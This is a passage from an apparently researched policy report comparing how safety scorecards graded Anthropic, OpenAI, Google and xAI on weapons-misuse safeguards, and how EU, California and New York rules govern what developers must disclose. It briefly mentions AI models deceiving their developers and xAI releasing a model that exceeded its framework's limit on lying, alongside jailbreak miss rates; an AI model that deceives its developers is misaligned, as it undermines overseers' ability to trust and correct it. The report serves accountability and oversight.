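Much of the difference probably arises because the reviewers saw different versions of the frameworks. A comparison sheet by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows that the winter reviewers had Google's framework of 22 September and xAI's of 20 August. In July SaferAI could have seen only the older versions, in xAI's case the unfinished February draft. The winter panel commended Google for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and for its early-warning evaluations. The two additions do not affect biological misuse, and Google had been using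 early warnings at least since the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in May. The September revision also reworded the CBRN threshold so that outsiders could no longer apply it. Google's framework grade therefore does not show whether its CBRN commitments had become clearer.

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later noticed xAI's missed deadline, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade only whether the sixteen original signatories had kept their promise. In February 2025 it reported that most of them, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

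The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The tracker is useful for checking whether a company published a policy as promised. It came out three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the February result does not cover the safeguards that followed.

### Counting disclosures at Stanford

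Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners at other universities take a different approach from the expert panels. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company disclosed well enough. Two researchers marked every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and discussed the indicators they disagreed on. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalised the scores by then, he had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

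The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed less in some areas, but the researchers had also replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. xAI scored 14, tied for the lowest score.

These totals cover everything from water use to training data. The groups of indicators that bear on misuse give a clearer picture.

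| Subject | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks: which ones the developer considered, how it tested them and who helped | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Mitigations: what they are, which risks they address and how well they work | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release, including bug bounties and reports of misuse | 57% | 71% | 43% | 0% |

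The group on mitigations has five indicators. A developer earns points for listing the protections added after the main training, matching each one to a risk, publishing how effective they are, letting outsiders reproduce the effectiveness test, and describing how it guards its model weights against theft. No company earned the point for reproducibility. Anthropic and OpenAI earned the other four, and Google earned two, for its list and its description of security.

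The effectiveness indicator is the closest to this report's subject, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM, of the 13 companies, earned the point for it. A company earns the point by disclosing the result, whether or not the result is good. Publishing its 20% miss rate under attack for the model Stanford scored could only have helped xAI's mark. An expert panel might well have marked xAI down for a weak filter on the same evidence. The two kinds of scorecard thus give companies conflicting incentives about publishing weak results.

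Stanford scored the flagship models of May 2025. OpenAI's 80% is for o3, which the company did not treat as High, and xAI's zeros are for Grok 3, two models before the first one with disclosed filter rates. With Grok 4's August card, xAI would probably have earned some points for listing its mitigations. The scores support the claim that xAI disclosed nothing useful in the spring, but they don't apply to disclosures made by the autumn.

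#### A bug bounty that counted once

Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses nearly everything that OpenAI does, and more. One of the two exceptions was the indicator for a bug bounty, for which only OpenAI earned the point. The winter AI Safety Index, published the same month, commended Anthropic for "relatively extensive bug bounty coverage".

Anthropic relies heavily on its bounty, so it is surprising that it did not get this point. This may be because Stanford asks for a *public* programme that covers the model in question. Anthropic's public challenge in February covered only a prototype, and the bounty on Opus 4 was a separate scheme. Someone who looked up only this indicator would learn the opposite of what the expert panel concluded.

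### Where the rankings agree

| Scorecard | What the graders looked at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Written frameworks | 35% | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | Safety practices in six domains | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.23) |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | The same, with newer evidence | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.17) |
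| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Number of subjects disclosed | First of the four | Third | Second | Last |

All of the graders put Anthropic first and xAI last, and Stein-Perlman did the same for safeguards against misuse. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders mostly read the same documents and also read one another's work. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and, in another domain, used AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research. If Anthropic had described a safeguard that didn't work, nearly all of the graders would have wrongly given it credit.

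Still, the highest and lowest grades rest on solid evidence about disclosure. Anthropic published an argument that outsiders could criticize in detail, with measurements for parts of it. xAI published no safeguard test for its weapons filters until after the institute had stopped collecting evidence for the winter index. Different weights would probably not put xAI above Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google swap places depending on the scorecard. OpenAI leads in both editions of the AI Safety Index and, by a wide margin, in SaferAI's ratings. Google leads in Stanford's total because it scored higher on subjects that have little to do with biology. It disclosed 33% of what Stanford asked about acquiring training data, against OpenAI's 8%, and 88% against 63% on how it releases and distributes its models. It also scored 50% on access to the model, where OpenAI scored zero. But OpenAI scored twice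 as high as Google on mitigations and three times as high on risks. Stanford's overall ranking of the two companies is therefore the wrong one to use for judging weapons safeguards, though its scores by subject agree with Stein-Perlman's reading.

### The 2026 grades

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, used a panel of seven to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic kept its C+ (2.66). OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, although its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Google stayed at C (2.01). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with an F (0.65).

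The top three all received a C+ in risk assessment, the domain with most of the evidence about testing. OpenAI narrowly led because of its wider range of evaluations and its outside testers. The new indicators covered safety incidents and military use, so the overall scores are not strictly comparable with December's.

xAI's decline owes little to its biological filters. Its grade for information sharing dropped from C to D, and for governance from D to F. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is the institute's survey, which xAI had answered in 2025 and did not answer in 2026. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and saw "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, giving the lack of data on automated AI research as the example.

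Yet xAI had published its first miss rates for weapons filters in November 2025, a few days after the winter index closed. These were the most informative misuse figures it had released, but its risk assessment grade then fell from D to D-. Reviewers may have given xAI credit for the figures and marked it down more for other things, or they may have looked mainly at the newer Grok 4.20 card, which omitted the miss rates.

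Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Misuse safeguards got little attention by comparison. The institute listed Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among several "constructive attempts" at existential safety, which covers controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and its panel called these attempts "entirely inadequate". That verdict doesn't measure how well the classifiers prevent weapons misuse.

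### Did any developer change its documents?

Stanford's scorecard had the clearest effect on disclosures, because its researchers let companies respond before the scores were final. Each company had a week to send a first reply to its draft scores, and many then argued their case in long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by about 10 points. This was the closest any of the scorecards came to a formal dispute over a grade.

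Google and OpenAI had filed their own reports at the start, but Anthropic and xAI had not, so the Stanford team compiled theirs from public sources with the help of an AI agent that ran on Claude. The agent found relevant information the human team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. This suggests that a company sometimes scores low only because its disclosures are scattered.

Some of the new disclosures concerned protecting model weights. Earlier researchers had found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published nothing on this. Stanford found that eight of its 13 companies now described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to companies releasing information for the index. The comparison is loose because the two groups of companies differ. The new disclosures still help readers, and the researchers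 note that they did little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point.

The Future of Life Institute had a smaller effect. After the July 2025 grades, Hardin (2025) published a press release titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. By the winter edition, Google had completed the survey and shared details of its whistleblowing policy, and the institute listed both as progress, as it did for Anthropic. Google's overall score rose by 0.32, the most of the four companies. Given the timing, the July grades may have prompted these changes, although Google had also been dealing with the British lawmakers' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro that August.

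The institute's advice had little visible effect on the safeguards themselves. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for measurable thresholds in December 2025 and again in July 2026. xAI, which the reviewers had credited with numerical thresholds, removed its 1-in-20 limit on dangerous answers from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so xAI's F does not reflect the change.

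## What does the law now require developers to publish, and what may they withhold?

No AI law required Anthropic, Google or xAI to publish anything about safeguards when they launched Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. Google released Deep Think, the last of the three, on 1 August 2025, one day before the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect. California's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU requires companies to send most of their evidence to a regulator in confidence, while the two states mainly require them to publish it.

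### Europe: a full report for the regulator, a summary for everyone else

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one detailed way to meet them. Signing is optional, and following the Code is strong but not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers weapons, so all four companies accepted the same commitments on misuse safeguards.

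Every signatory must examine the risk that its model helps someone carry out a CBRN attack. It must then send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each
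- a comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk from the model at its full ability
- every safety measure, why it is robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, and its limitations
- the kinds of thief that the company's security should stop, and how it stops them
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none

The random samples would have been especially useful for Grok 4. xAI reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful test requests, and readers could have seen from five of those requests how easy they were to refuse.

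A signatory may redact this report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit the justification on time. The company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

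The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the Code does not specify who decides what is necessary. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published, and they do not have to mark or explain the omissions. A company could therefore give the AI Office a complete safety case and give the public something like the Deep Think card.

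The Code does more to help outside testers publish their findings. After releasing a model, a signatory must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It also may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. A working jailbreak for biology would often fit that exception, so the deadline will probably help most with findings that are embarrassing but not dangerous.

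### California: a framework the company must obey

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The law's main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

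These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations, use outsiders to assess both, and protect unreleased model weights. The requirement to follow it is the biggest change from 2025, when a company that broke its own policy risked only criticism. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

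A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. For weapons, the model must be "providing expert-level assistance". The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion is sensible for textbook facts, but much of the help a novice might get consists of public facts that the model has gathered, ordered and corrected. A court would have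 to decide whether that help is "substantially similar" to the same facts scattered across papers.

The law also does not expressly require developers to report how well their safeguards work. A filter's miss rate could count as the result of a risk assessment, or as a step taken under the framework. A company could equally argue that it is neither, and report only that it has a filter.

#### What a company may cut

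SB 53 lets a developer make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The law does not require it to file that text with anyone.

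This duty would probably make Anthropic's unmarked cuts harder to repeat, although the law does not require developers to mark where each cut was made. A bigger gap is that the law requires only summaries, and leaving something out of a summary is not obviously redaction. OpenAI might not have to explain what it left out of the public summary of its internal Safeguards Report, whereas a company that published the whole report with a few redactions would have to justify each one.

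### New York, and what both states took out

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's wording closely, including the grounds for redaction. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026.

New York's law is a little more demanding in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office.

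The original RAISE Act would have required developers to disclose considerably more to outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit with a public summary, and a duty to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials. Under the final text, developers only have to keep redacted material for five years, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the audit requirement is gone. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

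California had already made the same two cuts. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law requires none. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of a company's internal use of its models confidential.

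Without audits, each state relies on the developer's own account. Anthropic claimed that its classifiers were running, and an independent auditor could have checked that claim against the list of places where they ran.

| | EU Code, for those who sign | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
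| Goes to a regulator | Full framework and Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use; disclosure statement |
| Goes to the public | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report |
| Must explain cuts to the public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
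| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect any of these companies' launch plans, so the state laws will depend on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit to deter violations. It is also unclear under SB 53 whether a report six weeks late counts as one violation or many.

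### The 2025 documents under California's rules

If SB 53 had applied in 2025 and Claude Opus 4, Deep Think and Grok 4 had all exceeded its computing threshold, outsiders would have had to trust the companies on this, because the transparency report need not state how much computing a company used. The revenue test would have been easier to check. xAI probably met it through the social network X, which it had bought in March 2025, because affiliates' revenue counts.

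| Duty | Opus 4 documents | Deep Think card | Grok 4 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers the model | Met | Met | Failed for 42 days |
| Publish a report by the day of release | Met | Met | Failed for 42 days |
| Summarise risk assessments and results | Met | Met | Met late, with a gap |
| Describe the role of outside evaluators | Met | Met, without names | Met late, for hacking only |
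| Justify redactions on permitted grounds | Partly | Met for the threat models | None declared |

#### Opus 4

Anthropic's safeguards report would not have satisfied the law by itself, because the tests of what the model could do were in the system card. Anthropic published both on launch day. The law allows a company to include the transparency report in a larger document but doesn't mention splitting it across several, though a court seems very unlikely to penalize that.

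It is less clear whether SB 53 would allow the redactions. Anthropic's wish to avoid helping attackers fits the public-safety ground, but its "proprietary information" qualifies only if it is a trade secret, which is a narrower category. Anthropic also withheld its documentation on partners' platforms "for confidentiality reasons", but SB 53 protects the developer's trade secrets and does not mention a partner's. The law provides no ground for withholding the preliminary analyses that Anthropic was still refining.

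Anthropic would have a good argument that the redaction rules don't cover the safeguards report. The rules apply to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, and the system card may already have met that requirement. If so, the safeguards report was voluntary, and Anthropic could redact it as it liked.

#### Deep Think

Google's card does surprisingly well against the law's requirements. It came out with the model, reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and described what outside testers had found so far. Google withheld its threat models "to prevent misuse", which is a public-safety reason. It could also withhold its safety case, since the law does not require anyone to publish one. Stating that Google had written the safety case and that a council had reviewed it would arguably be an adequate summary of a step taken under the framework. A card could therefore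 meet every duty in the table without giving any figure for how well the model's weapons safeguards work.

It is less certain that Google would have had to publish a card for Deep Think at all. The duty covers a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and SB 53 requires each company's framework to explain how the company decides what qualifies. Google did this in April 2026, counting a modification as substantial if the new version has meaningful new capabilities that could materially undermine the case for accepting the risk. Deep Think set off an alert, so it would surely have qualified, but Google would have made that decision itself.

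SB 53 might also have changed how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental" and made available 22 days before publishing the model's first card. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have claimed this exception because it had said it wanted feedback, but the argument is weak for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

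#### Grok 4

xAI would have failed on launch day. It had published no card, and its only published policy, the February draft, did not apply to models already in development. The card of 20 August would have repaired most of this. It gives test results for the model without safeguards, mentions outside testers and lists the mitigations.

xAI's framework sets a 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results of assessments under their frameworks, and a test against this limit is such an assessment. xAI did not say whether Grok 4 met the limit. Google could not have made the same omission, because its framework contains no such number. SB 53 thus places more obligations on a company that sets itself a precise limit than on one that sets a vague limit.

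xAI's description of its refusal test, which implied that the results covered six languages when they covered only English, raises a separate issue. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. xAI corrected the mistake three months later, which would support a claim of good faith.

Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest case for a penalty. xAI released it even though it exceeded the limit on lying in the company's six-day-old framework, and failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation. xAI could point to a clause in the framework that allows a release when the expected benefits outweigh the risk shown by a particular benchmark. If a court accepted that defense, the duty to comply would barely constrain any company that includes a similar clause.

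### The same documents under the Code

Readers can't apply the Code to these releases with the same confidence, because the public can't see what a company would have sent to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic's internal safeguards report already contained the core of a Model Report. It argues that the risk is acceptable and names developments that would weaken that argument. Anthropic would have had to restore the passages it cut and add the random samples. Google would have had to submit the substance of its safety case and its red-teaming results.

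xAI would have had the most to add. Its public documents contain a verdict of low risk but no argument that the filters withstand attack, which the Code expects in detail. Even with the longest permitted delay, the AI Office would have had a full report by about the end of July, three weeks before the public saw the card.

### The laws in the companies' own documents

xAI mentions California's law most directly. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), issued two days before SB 53 took effect, states that it complies with the law and quotes its definition of catastrophic risk. xAI also reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and "our intellectual property". Intellectual property is a broader category than trade secrets, so xAI cannot rely on the whole of it in a document the law requires. The framework lists benchmark results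 among the things xAI "may" publish, although for the results of its risk assessments this is no longer a choice.

In April 2026, xAI published the Grok 4.20 card, the first Grok card since the law took effect. xAI's framework still included the 1-in-20 limit, but the company reported that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge and gave no rate. That may count as a "summary" under the law, but readers cannot tell from it whether the system met the limit.

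Two months later, a new framework without the limit took effect. California required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days if removing the limit was a material modification, which seems likely because it was the only numerical test of misuse. The Code is stricter about what replaced the limit because it requires measurable risk tiers, and xAI's public text on CBRN risks does not define where any tier begins. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted framework within five business days, so it may have numbers that the public does not.

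Google's April 2026 framework uses much of the Code's vocabulary, including "post-market monitoring" and the test of whether something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting a risk. It also links to an Anthropic page on complying with SB 53. But Google still only "aims" to share information with governments, and only when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated danger. By signing the Code, Google committed to more than this, since a Model Report is due whether or not the model is dangerous.

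### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to use these powers. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls under these rules until 2 August 2026. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. The first annual report on safety incidents from the state's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, and will combine and anonymise the cases. New York's first report is due a year later. Neither state has to announce that it is questioning a company, so the public might not know about an inquiry for some time.

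These laws might not cover a lapse like Anthropic's missing filters. For eleven months, contractors who rated and conversed with Claude used it without the biological classifiers. Under SB 53 this was probably not deployment, because the contractors had access mainly to develop and evaluate the model. It was also not a "critical safety incident", which generally requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. California could act only by arguing that Anthropic had broken its own framework, or that its February 2026 rating of "very low" risk was misleading. Anthropic could answer that it had made that rating in good faith.

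The Code deals with such a failure better. Signatories must leave a safety margin for safeguards that someone might switch off, and must update the Model Report when they learn that their justification no longer holds. For any model the Code covers, Anthropic would therefore have had to tell the AI Office within a reasonable time if the discovery materially weakened its justification.

The duty to update the report starts only once the company has noticed the problem. The contractors were best placed to notice this problem, but late changes to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis.
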